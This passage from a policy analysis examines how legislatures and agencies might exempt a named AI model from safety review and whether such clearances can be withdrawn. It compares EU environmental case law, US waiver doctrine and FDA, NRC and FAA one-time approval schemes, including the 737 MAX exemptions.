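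First, the legislature itself must adopt the project in detail. The act must give the developer the right to proceed and include everything relevant to the environmental assessment. Second, the legislature must have the information that an assessment would provide, including at least a description of the project's site, design and size, the measures planned to limit harm, and the data needed to identify and assess the main environmental effects.

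Legislators may use information that officials gathered earlier. But an act does not qualify if it merely ratifies an existing permit and refers to "overriding reasons in the general interest", with no real legislative examination. National courts must check whether an act qualifies by looking at the act, the preparatory documents and the debates. If national law gives no court the power to do this, any court with a relevant case before it must check anyway, and must disregard the act if it fails.

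Four months later, in *Solvay and Others v Région wallonne* (2012), the European Court of Justice confirmed the test and also applied it to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information and to the courts. One of the ratified permits in that case was for a private company's management and training centre.

The EU has since narrowed the exception through a 2014 amendment, Directive 2014/52/EU. A specific act of national legislation can now excuse a project only from the rules on public consultation, and only if the directive's aims are still met, so the assessment itself must still take place.

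An American court asks whether Congress changed the law. Unlike the European court, it does not ask what the legislators had read. This is partly because Congress was waiving its own rules, whereas the Walloon parliament was trying to avoid a duty imposed by a higher authority. The EU's legislature is as free as Congress to waive its own rules, and did so in Article 111 of the AI Act, which exempts systems that nobody had examined.

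The Belgian rulings concern environmental law and do not apply directly to AI. But the AI Act has no similar exception for national legislation. If Germany passed a law deeming Birch's hiring program to comply with the Act, a German court would have to disregard that law and apply the Act.

The *Boxus* test is a good way to judge a pre-clearance in any jurisdiction. The Model A clause would come close to passing if the legislators had the March report, debated its findings and wrote the exact weights and duties into the act. It would fail if the sponsor had only assured the chamber that Model A had been reviewed and was important to the economy. No American constitutional rule requires a legislature to meet this standard, but it can choose to.

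### Repeal, and duties under other governments' laws

A legislature cannot bind its successors with an ordinary statute. A later majority could repeal even a clause stating that Model A will "never again" need a safety review, though the developer might then claim compensation. But repeal can be slow: if Model A helped someone carry out an attack, the exemption would remain in force until both chambers passed a new bill and the governor or president signed it.

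A later legislature also has to say explicitly that any new tests it adds to section 10 apply to Model A. Otherwise, the developer could rely on the principle from *Robertson* to argue that its specific exemption survives a general amendment. It might well win, unless the clause is tied to section 10 as it stood on a set date. The clause would not cover the same tests if they were in a new section 11, because it refers only to section 10.

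A legislature also cannot exempt a system from requirements outside its authority. Illinois could excuse Model A from the state's own audits, but not from a federal audit, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Illinois could not excuse the developer from California's requirement to publish a safety framework either.

Congress can remove state duties as well as federal ones, as the FRONTIER Act would do for several kinds of state AI rules. Section 324's ban on lawsuits even covered permits that state agencies issue under federal law. A developer that wanted a named model cleared throughout the United States would therefore have to persuade Congress, and would still have to comply with the AI Act if it sold the model in Europe.

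## Can an agency grant such an exemption, and can it be withdrawn?

A federal agency may exempt a named AI system from a duty that Congress imposed only if an existing statute gives the agency that power, although Congress itself can rewrite section 10. The agency can usually withdraw the exemption later if it gives good reasons and follows the right procedure, and it seldom has to pay compensation.

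### Where the power to waive comes from

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, states the rule in a footnote to *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). Agencies cannot issue waivers or exemptions unless the law authorises them to, and even then they may not do so arbitrarily.

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) accepts that an agency might have an implied power to waive a requirement in a trivial individual case, but argues that waiving it for everyone it covers needs a relatively express grant of that power.

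Congress often grants agencies small waiver powers. For example, the Secretary of Agriculture may waive the official inspection of grain for export in an emergency, or when doing so would not impair the aims of the law. Barron and Rakoff call this "little waiver". A "big waiver" lets an agency set aside the central provisions of a statute. The Obama administration used such a power to revamp much of the No Child Left Behind Act, the main federal law on school funding. Another lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any statute when building a fence along the Mexican border.

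Barron and Rakoff defend big waiver on practical grounds. Congress is more willing to write a detailed rule if it knows that an agency can relax the rule later. The detailed rule also serves as a standard of comparison, because telling an agency to do something as effective as a specified scheme is more precise than telling it to do something effective. And a divided Congress may be unable to update an outdated statute. This last argument is clearly strong for AI, where testing methods can become obsolete within a year or two.

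Barron and Rakoff also concede that legislators can take credit for a strict rule they expect never to take effect, and leave the president with the political blame for waiving it. Greve and Parrish, in *Administrative Law Without Congress*, group big waivers with "rewrites" and "shell games". Sagy (2017) replies in *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, drawing on the legal scholar Louis Jaffe instead of James Landis, the New Deal theorist of agency power on whom Barron and Rakoff build.

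The constitutional objection is that an agency that waives a statute has in effect repealed it, which only Congress and the president, acting together, can do. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel certain spending and tax provisions within five days of their enactment. Barron and Rakoff read the decision narrowly, because in five days a president could hardly have learned anything Congress did not know, so a cancellation simply rejected Congress's choice. On that reading, an agency's decision to clear a model after examining new test results is much easier to defend.

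Courts are stricter about whether Congress granted a big waiver. The Communications Act allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to "modify" any requirement in a section that made telephone companies file their rates. The FCC made filing optional for all long-distance companies except the dominant one. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "modify" means to change moderately, and that removing the statute's central requirement for 40 percent of a major sector was not moderate. Barron and Rakoff read the case as requiring Congress to grant a big waiver clearly.

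If section 10 said only that the agency "may modify" its requirements, the agency could probably accept a shorter report on Model A but would have more trouble excusing Model A from review altogether. If the agency excused the leading models of the three largest developers, little would remain of a law written for models like those. Courts would not have to accept the agency's own view of its powers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to agencies on what their statutes mean.

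Mark and Scher also conclude that no existing agency has clear authority to restrict the release of frontier models in general. So federal agencies currently have no general safety review from which they could exempt Model A.

### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran into the limits of its authority when it tried to assess software developers and rely less on reviews of each product. Many medical devices need FDA authorisation before sale, including some software that diagnoses or treats disease. In July 2017 the agency launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. A developer that showed a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a streamlined review for its products and monitor them once in use.

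The FDA chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more parties the same questions, according to the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

The FDA also had to limit the formal pilot to one legal route, known as De Novo, for new types of device with no close predecessor. Few of the participants' products qualified, so the agency could not test the scheme on many products. It also could not confine the scheme's effects to the companies in the pilot, because any special conditions it set for a participant's device would have applied to every later device that was substantially equivalent, whoever made it.

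In the pilot's tests, FDA staff checked whether a company appraisal could replace some of the paperwork in applications the agency had already reviewed. A bare statement that the company was precertified worked, as did a detailed report, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. The staff also prepared mock applications for new products and compared them with the real ones. Every real application still went through the ordinary review.

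The FDA collected 250 possible indicators and metrics of a company's performance, on matters such as complaints, defects and security. But it began the appraisals before settling its criteria, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. It could not make participants supply more information than the law already required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

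In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under the agency's existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority, and who felt vindicated.

Legislation would not have solved every problem, because the FDA found that company appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It found these reviews especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices, and it could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. These findings are a reason for caution about Illinois's SB 3444, which would give a developer credit for all its future models. A well-run company can still build a model with a dangerous capability,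 which may be new even to the company.

### Waivers, letters, approvals and test results

Agencies give several kinds of assurance, and a developer that confuses them may think it has more protection than it does.

| Assurance | Whom it binds | What the developer gets | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The agency, while the waiver lasts | Conduct that would break the rule is lawful | Court challenges to the waiver, and duties under other laws |
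| No-action letter | Usually nobody | A low risk of enforcement by one agency | The agency changes its mind, or someone else sues |
| Binding approval | The agency, until the approval ends | Permission, or a finding that the product meets the rule | Withdrawal, lawsuits over harm, and duties under other laws |
| Voluntary test result | Nobody | Evidence to show customers and regulators | Any later review or enforcement |

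The main difference, according to Barron and Rakoff, is that "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way". If an agency declines to act against Model A, the developer is still breaking the law. The agency can change its mind and bring a case until the time limit runs out, and each new violation restarts that limit.

In a no-action letter, agency staff tell a company that they do not intend to recommend enforcement if it does what it has described. The best-known letters come from the Securities and Exchange Commission. A federal appeals court noted that such a letter does not prevent the Commission from acting later, although the Commission rarely has. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or other agencies.

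In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, which uses a machine-learning model to judge loan applicants. The letter concerned the federal law against discrimination in lending, and the Bureau issued a new one in 2020. The assurance was tied to a particular model. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to the model, and the Bureau wanted time to examine them. Upstart asked the Bureau to end the letter so that the company could make the changes without waiting.

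Tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, belong in the last row of the table. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Mark and Scher describe as a non-regulatory agency. Its statute lets it set standards and arrange voluntary commitments, but not enforce them or penalise anyone. An agreement with CAISI can settle how its staff get access to a model and what they may disclose, but CAISI has no review requirement of its own that it could waive. A later regulator could accept CAISI's findings as evidence or ignore them.

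A good result would not restrain even the rest of the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an 8 July Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress, the administration then gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. This worked much like an approval for OpenAI, but no statute backed it, so it cannot excuse the company from any legal duty.

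### AI sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules for a limited time and reports the results. Utah created one for AI in 2024, and Texas followed with a law that took effect in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025.

| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Utah, as enacted in 2024 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
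| Who can enter | Companies that develop or use AI and can explain the benefits, risks and safeguards | Companies with enough expertise and money for the test, and a plan to monitor risks | Applicants that assess benefits and risks and show compliance with federal AI law |
| What the programme relaxes | Federal regulations named in the application | State rules or penalties, as set out in an agreement | State laws and regulations, except the AI act's own prohibitions |
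| How long it lasts | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 | Up to 36 months, with an extension for good cause |

Utah has made agreements with several kinds of health business. An early one was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. In January 2026 the state announced that a system from Doctronic could renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, once doctors had checked an initial batch. These agreements cover rules about particular uses of AI, such as who may practise medicine, not tests for catastrophic risks.

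A sandbox is in effect a waiver that the state grants in exchange for information about what happens. Under the Texas law, a participant reports every quarter, and the state can remove a system that poses an undue risk to public safety. This arrangement is fair for a small test but harder to defend for ten years, because by then the system is a product on the market.

The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends precautions for waivers that suit both sandboxes and clearances. Agencies should announce how long a waiver lasts, treat similar parties alike and publish written reasons where they can. An agency that keeps granting similar waivers should consider changing the rule. If five models in a row get the same exemption from section 10(a), for example, the requirement is probably badly drafted.

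### When an agency changes its mind

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed the FCC's decision to start penalising isolated swear words on television, which it had previously tolerated. The Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and has good reasons for it. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. But it must explain the change in more detail if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

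In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the department's decision to end a programme that had let about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children stay and work there. Everyone in the case accepted that the department could end the programme. The Court ruled against it because it had not properly considered how people had relied on the programme in planning their lives, or whether it could keep the protection from deportation without the other benefits. The department was free to try again with better reasons.

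A developer that has spent money in reliance on a clearance can therefore insist that the agency consider the loss, but it usually cannot force the agency to honor the clearance. In disputes between private parties, a court may hold one side to an assurance on which the other reasonably relied. This doctrine, called estoppel, almost never succeeds against the federal government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired welder lost six months of disability pension because he had relied on wrong official advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, and observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

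A contract can make the government liable for damages when it changes the rules. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy lenders to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and some of the acquiring lenders collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the rules but that the government had to pay damages, because it had agreed by contract to bear the cost of such a change. An ordinary approval contains no such promise, and a testing agreement would contain one only if an official with the authority to make it had written it in.

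A developer might also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that money invested in a model might support such a claim if the government restricts the model's release. The claim would be weak if the agency had only restored a review that other models already undergo, since the developer would keep the weights and could still sell access to them.

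### A dangerous capability in month eight

Suppose a statute lets an agency clear a model for two years after an independent review. The agency clears Model A in March, partly because reviewers found that it could not take control of an industrial network. In the eighth month, a testing group shows that the model can take control of one.

The agency should look first at the clearance itself. If, under its terms, a new capability finding ends the exemption, the agency only has to establish that the finding was made, because the developer never had a right to an exemption beyond that point. Mark and Scher draw on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which a lecturer on a one-year contract had no claim to a second year because the contract defined what he was owed. They suggest that AI licences should expire unless renewed, so that no company acquires an indefinite entitlement.

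If the clearance has no such condition, the agency needs some other power to reopen it. Agencies can generally reconsider their decisions within a reasonable time, unless Congress has set another procedure. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the FDA had rescinded its clearance of a knee implant after deciding the clearance was a mistake. The D.C. Circuit held that the FDA should have used the slower reclassification process in its statute. Eight months may also be too late for an informal correction. A legislature that wants clearances to be revocable should therefore write that power into the law.

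With that power, the agency can easily give its reasons. The new result contradicts a finding that the clearance relied on, so under *Fox* the agency has to explain the conflict in detail, which it can do by publishing the test. It should also consider the customers who use Model A, and whether a narrower step would be enough, such as ending the exemption only for versions connected to outside tools.

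The federal Administrative Procedure Act counts a "statutory exemption" as a licence. Before withdrawing one, an agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to correct the problem. It can skip this step if public health or safety requires it. Mark and Scher expect courts to let an agency act against a dangerous AI model first and hold a hearing afterwards, as courts have allowed for the seizure of diseased food.

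How quickly an agency can withdraw a clearance depends heavily on the clearance's form. The agency can withdraw an order about one model by issuing another order. If it issued the clearance as a regulation, it may have to make a new regulation to end it. By Mark and Scher's figures, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 60 days open for public comment and another 90 days in final review. That is 240 days, not counting drafting, so Model A could stay exempt until month sixteen unless the agency could justify an emergency rule.

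Withdrawal restores the duty to put Model A through a section 10 review, but the developer can keep selling the model in the meantime unless section 10 or another law forbids it. The developer would not normally owe penalties for skipping the review in the first eight months, because the clearance made that lawful. If the agency had issued only a no-action letter, it could in principle pursue the developer for those months. If the legislature had exempted Model A by name, the agency could not restore the duty, even after an alarming test result.

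## How does one-time approval work for medical software, reactors and aircraft?

Three American regulators already approve complicated products once and then skip part of a later review. The FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for updating its medical software. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certifies a reactor design that power companies can then use at many sites. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer rely partly on an older airliner's certificate when it seeks approval for a new version. Statutes allow all three to do this, so they avoid the legal problem that ended the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot.

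| | Medical software | Reactors | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | A device and a list of future changes to it | A named standard design | A design, and later each change to it |
| What the approval replaces | A new submission for each listed change | A fresh review of the same design for each plant | Compliance of unaffected parts with newer standards |
| What reopens the matter | A change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's tests | A rule change on one of seven grounds, or an order about one plant | A significant change, or one so extensive that it needs a new certificate |

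### Planned updates to medical software

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the FDA to modify an authorised device significantly. This is a poor fit for software that learns from data, which a company may want to retrain several times a year. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, provides an alternative called a predetermined change control plan.

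The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts that the FDA recommends:

1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), an authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, so the manufacturer must carry out the updates exactly as the plan specifies. The plan covers data, training, testing, labelling, cybersecurity and deployment. The manufacturer must make a new submission for any change that is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria.

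Suppose a company, Cedar, sells a program that flags brain scans with signs of a stroke so that a radiologist reads them first. Cedar's plan lets it retrain the program on scans from more hospitals and more makes of scanner. Each new version must find at least 90 percent of the strokes in a fresh set of 200 scans from stroke patients and raise no more false alarms than the old version. The impact assessment covers the risk that the program will get worse on old scanners as it improves on new ones.

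If a retrained version passes, Cedar can release it at once. If it finds only 88 percent of the strokes, Cedar cannot release it under the plan. A version that also looks for brain tumours needs a new submission because the plan does not mention tumours. Cedar would also need a new submission to replace the test with an easier set of scans.

The FDA reviewer should check the number of test cases and permitted attempts as carefully as the pass mark, because a weak version can pass by luck. A version that finds 87 percent of strokes on average would reach a 90 percent pass mark on 200 scans about 12 percent of the time. If Cedar tested five such versions, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 50 percent. With 2,000 scans in each test, a version that weak would almost never pass.

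Birch's retraining plan under the EU's AI Act works much like Cedar's, but the act lets some providers assess their own plans, whereas the FDA must authorise Cedar's plan before Cedar can use it. Unlike Pre-Cert, the FDA's scheme also requires each new version to pass a test.

A plan of this kind allows Cedar to retrain its program but doesn't require it to. If a hospital changes how it takes its scans, the program may get worse even though nobody has altered it, and the plan helps only if Cedar then retrains it.

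The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans does not bind manufacturers. The agency published a final version in December 2024, and the current version is dated 18 August 2025 (Yoo 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The 2024 version largely kept to the earlier draft (Baumhardt 2025, *Small Change*), but it covers AI in general and not just machine learning. In August 2024 the FDA also drafted guidance on using these plans for devices without AI (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*).

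### Certified reactor designs

A reactor is much harder to update than a program, so the NRC's approval concentrates on the original design. In a standard design certification, the NRC approves a complete design by regulation, without reference to any site. NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) lists five designs with a certification in effect, including Westinghouse's AP1000. A company that wants to build one cites the certification in its licence application, and the NRC reviews only what the certification left open, such as site-specific matters.

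Under section 52.63 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Finality of standard design certifications*), the commission "shall treat as resolved" the matters it resolved when it certified a reactor design. Someone who opposes a new AP1000 reactor can argue about the flood risk at the site but, with narrow exceptions, cannot demand a second review of the certified cooling system.

While the certification is in effect, the NRC may change it or add requirements only if it finds that the change does one of seven things:

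1. brings the design or the plants that use it into line with the regulations in force when the NRC certified the design
2. is necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety or national security
3. reduces an unnecessary burden while maintaining protection
4. supplies detailed design information that inspectors need
5. corrects a material error
6. substantially increases safety, reliability or security at a cost that the improvement justifies
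7. makes plants more standardised.

The first item protects the designer from later rules in the same way as the narrower Model A clause, which refers to section 10 "as in force on 1 March". The second item limits that protection. It covers changes necessary for adequate protection, and it is the only item for which the NRC does not have to consider whether a change's benefits justify its costs for existing plants.

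The NRC must also give notice and take public comments, and the change normally applies to every plant that uses the design. It can impose a new requirement on the certified part of a single plant's design only to enforce the original rules or ensure adequate protection, and only in special circumstances. It must consider whether those circumstances outweigh any safety lost by making that plant different from the others. Standardisation helps safety because operators and inspectors can apply what they learn at one plant to others like it.

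The company that runs a plant can also depart from the detailed design without prior approval, subject to another NRC rule, as long as it does not change the design described in the certification. It must keep a record of every departure until its licence ends.

### From fifteen years to forty

Until 2025, a reactor design certification lasted 15 years. When the NRC chose that period in 1989, it expected power companies to build and run the reactors within that time, so that renewals could draw on experience. It later found that 15 years was too short, and that applicants and staff were spending money on renewals that contained no new lessons. In September 2025 the NRC extended the period to 40 years for both existing and new certifications. The AP1000's certification now runs until February 2046, according to Westinghouse.

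The NRC expects the change to save about $57 million over 65 years, split roughly equally between the agency and industry, without reducing safety. It argues that a renewal review finds little when there is no operating experience to examine, and that section 52.63 lets the agency act whenever a problem appears.

That is reasonable if someone notices the problem. A renewal date requires the agency to review the design even if nobody has reported a problem. A lack of experience is also a reason to be less sure of the original finding. Under the old expiry dates, certifications for two other designs, the AP600 and the System 80+, lapsed because no one applied in time to renew them.

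### Aircraft attacks as a new hazard

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC had to decide how to address the possibility of a large airliner hitting a reactor. The NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactor Designs* (2007) proposed an assessment of such a crash for certain new designs. The final rule of June 2009 required applicants for new power reactors to perform this assessment.

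The applicant must use realistic analysis to find design features that limit the damage with less reliance on operator action. NRC's *Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspections* summarises the standard as requiring that either the core stay cooled or the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, stay intact. The spent fuel must also stay cooled or the structure around it must stay sound.

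The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) was already certified when the rule appeared. In June 2009, STP Nuclear Operating Company, a Texas operator, applied to amend the certification. According to the NRC, the company proposed another way to inject water into the reactor, better fire barriers and doors, and stronger structural barriers. The commission later approved the amendment by rule.

So the NRC could address the new hazard in a design it had already certified without reopening every other settled question. An AI law could likewise require Model A to take a new test and let it keep its credit for the tests in the March report.

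The rule was less demanding for reactors that were already running. NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) describes the rule as an enhanced level of protection, beyond the "adequate protection" that the commission already required. This matters because, under section 52.63, a change needed for adequate protection can go ahead regardless of cost, while an extra margin of safety has to be worth what it costs. If an AI clearance could be reopened only for "serious" new risks, someone would likewise have to decide which risks are serious.

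Exempting existing reactors from a new rule is easier to defend than exempting existing AI models from a new test. Strengthening the walls of a finished plant is expensive and sometimes impractical, but testing a model that is already on sale costs about the same as testing one just before its release.

### Reactors that another department has tested

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to overhaul its regulations. Section 5(d) requires the NRC to create a faster route to approval for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Defense Department has already authorised and tested, and that have shown they can function safely. According to the NRC (2026), the order says the agency's review shall focus "solely" on risks from the new uses that an NRC licence would permit, and not revisit risks that either department has already addressed.

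Read literally, that is close to deemed compliance, where one agency's finding settles the matter for another even if the two applied different standards. The NRC's regulations do not go that far. The agency already accepted two ways of showing that a novel reactor performs its safety functions, and the rule it proposed in April 2026 added a third, under which an applicant can rely on information from the earlier authorisation and testing. The applicant must explain how that authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and address any change in the design, hazards, site or safety assumptions.

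Suppose a company has run a small reactor at an Army base for three years and now wants to sell the same model to a factory on the edge of a town. The company can reuse its measurements of how the fuel behaves at high temperature in the new application, but it needs a new estimate of how many people an accident would harm, because more people live near the factory. If the Army accepted a higher risk than the NRC does for civilian plants, the NRC also can't rely on the Army's conclusion that the reactor is safe enough.

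The NRC received 136 comments. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the ordinary route slow and expensive. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy agencies. Opponents worried that the other departments' data might be classified, and that those departments' risk thresholds and containment practices differ from those for civilian plants.

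The NRC finalised the rule in October 2026 and added language confirming that applicants must still meet every requirement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes the agency as saying, "Nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review." Applicants must also identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

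The rule therefore replaces repeated technical work on the same question, which is why it is worth copying. If a future AI regulator wanted to use the results of CAISI's voluntary tests, it could require the developer to show which result addresses which part of section 10, and what has changed since the tests. The earlier work would count towards Model A's review, but its approval would not rest on the verdict of a body that applied a different standard, or none.

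An independent review also requires reviewers, and the NRC has lost staff. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". An agency short of experts may accept another department's conclusion because it has nobody to check it, regardless of what the regulation requires.

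Guidance on the new route took effect on 23 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), and its use is optional. A 553-page proposal from July 2026 would rewrite core parts of the reactor regulations, including those on design certification. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". He would rather offer applicants several sets of rules than keep making exceptions to one.

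### Type certificates and changed aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Manufacturers then keep changing the design for decades, adding new engines, electronics and seats. The FAA has to decide whether each change must meet current safety standards or may meet the older ones used for the original certificate.

The general rule is strict. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. But a manufacturer may use older standards in three situations:

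- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The part in question is not affected by the change.
- The part is affected, but meeting the newer standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA sets special conditions for a design feature too novel for the current standards to cover adequately. eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

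*Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (FAA, 2013) explains that the FAA adopted this approach in 2000 because small approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original aircraft. The agency must therefore judge each change together with all relevant earlier ones. An AI developer that releases a slightly better model every month poses the same problem.

Before 2012, a manufacturer had to show that the whole "changed product" met the standards. The FAA then narrowed the wording, so the manufacturer now has to show this only for the change and the areas it affects, according to FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012). This saves a lot of work on small changes such as new seats, but it leaves unanticipated effects outside the review.

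### What happened with the 737 MAX

Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, whose type certificate dates from 1967. Two of the new airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that in both crashes, flight-control software absent from the previous generation of 737s had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a wrong reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

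The earlier 737s could not fail in this way, so their long safety record was no evidence about this failure. The software was a small part of the aircraft, but it changed what a faulty sensor could do and how quickly the pilots had to respond.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which called for work on the changed-product rule. An advisory committee has been working on the details since 2024. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), submitted to the FAA in July, makes more than two dozen recommendations. Several concern problems that a pre-clearance law would also have.

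The committee wants the FAA to publish a standard method for identifying the areas a change affects. Manufacturers would apply it repeatedly and expand the affected area as they learn more. The committee also wants a clear definition of the "assumptions used for certification", since a change that invalidates one of them is automatically significant. Finally, it wants the FAA to address the need for public notice and comment when the agency excuses a manufacturer from a newer standard because meeting it would be impractical.

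To decide whether a modified aircraft needs a new type certificate, regulators now assess "the proposed change". The committee would also have them compare the finished aircraft with a fixed "reference type design", so that a manufacturer could not avoid a new certificate by making a large change in small steps. But the committee wants some exceptions for extensive changes, and it would not require a new certificate just because of a large change in a single respect, such as weight.

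Even experts find definitions of this kind hard to get right. A group of international aviation authorities warned that the committee's earlier definition of a "product level change" was complex and imprecise, and might alter how many changes count as significant, for example by reducing the number. The committee agreed to simplify it. Aviation regulators have worked with these terms for more than 25 years, so legislators are unlikely to settle the meaning of "substantial modification" for AI in one sentence.

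### The 2022 statute for the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The 2020 act also required a more modern system for alerting pilots to faults, with a deadline in December 2022. Boeing's 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 used the older system and would not be certified by then. Supporters of the aircraft warned Congress that keeping the deadline could threaten the two models and lead to job losses, Gulf Times reported. Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for them. Families of people killed in the crashes opposed lifting the deadline, as did Chesley "Sully" Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, and Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee.

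Congress lifted the requirement for the two aircraft in a spending law of late December 2022. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, the FAA could now certify them without changes to their alerting systems. In return, Boeing had to pay for two more limited improvements across the MAX fleet:

- a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which gives the aircraft a third source of that measurement
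- a switch that lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

The obligation covers the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which the FAA had already certified. The U.S. Code names five models, from the 737-7 to the 737-10, and includes their other variants. Equivalent changes that the FAA considers appropriate also meet the requirement. Starting three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, nobody may operate a 737 MAX without the improvements, according to the text AirInsight quotes. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* also mentions restrictions on airworthiness certificates.

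This is one of the clearest American examples of a legislature relaxing a safety requirement for particular products, but it is narrower than the Model A clause. Congress removed one design standard and left certification in place, so the FAA still had to decide whether the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were safe. In exchange for the exemption, Congress required retrofits that address the kind of sensor fault and confusing alerts that contributed to the crashes. Older MAX models might not have received these retrofits without the law, though *Aviation Week* says many people already expected them.

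One could also argue that pilots are safer if every MAX they fly presents alerts in the same way. That is a better argument for the exemption than the number of orders, which has nothing to do with whether the older alerting system is good enough. If Congress exempts a product whenever many customers are waiting for it, manufacturers have less reason to meet the next deadline.

The retrofit deadline is weak because its three years begin only when the FAA certifies the 737-10. Any delay to that aircraft also delays the deadline for improving the ones already carrying passengers, and if the FAA never certified it, the deadline would never arrive. An AI law with the same structure might let a developer postpone repairs to Model A until the agency had approved Model B, so a calendar date would be safer.

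### How well each regulator can predict behaviour

A one-time approval is only as good as the regulator's ability to predict what the product will do afterwards. That ability differs a good deal between medical software, reactors and aircraft.

Of the three, reactors are probably the most predictable. Engineers can calculate temperatures and pressures from well-tested physics, and the plant has to match a fixed description. Surprises tend to come from outside the plant, as with the 2001 attacks using hijacked airliners. Engineers understand the physics of aircraft just as well, and they can also test the finished aircraft in flight before it carries passengers. But it was much harder to predict how the 737 MAX's new software would interact with a faulty sensor and startled pilots.

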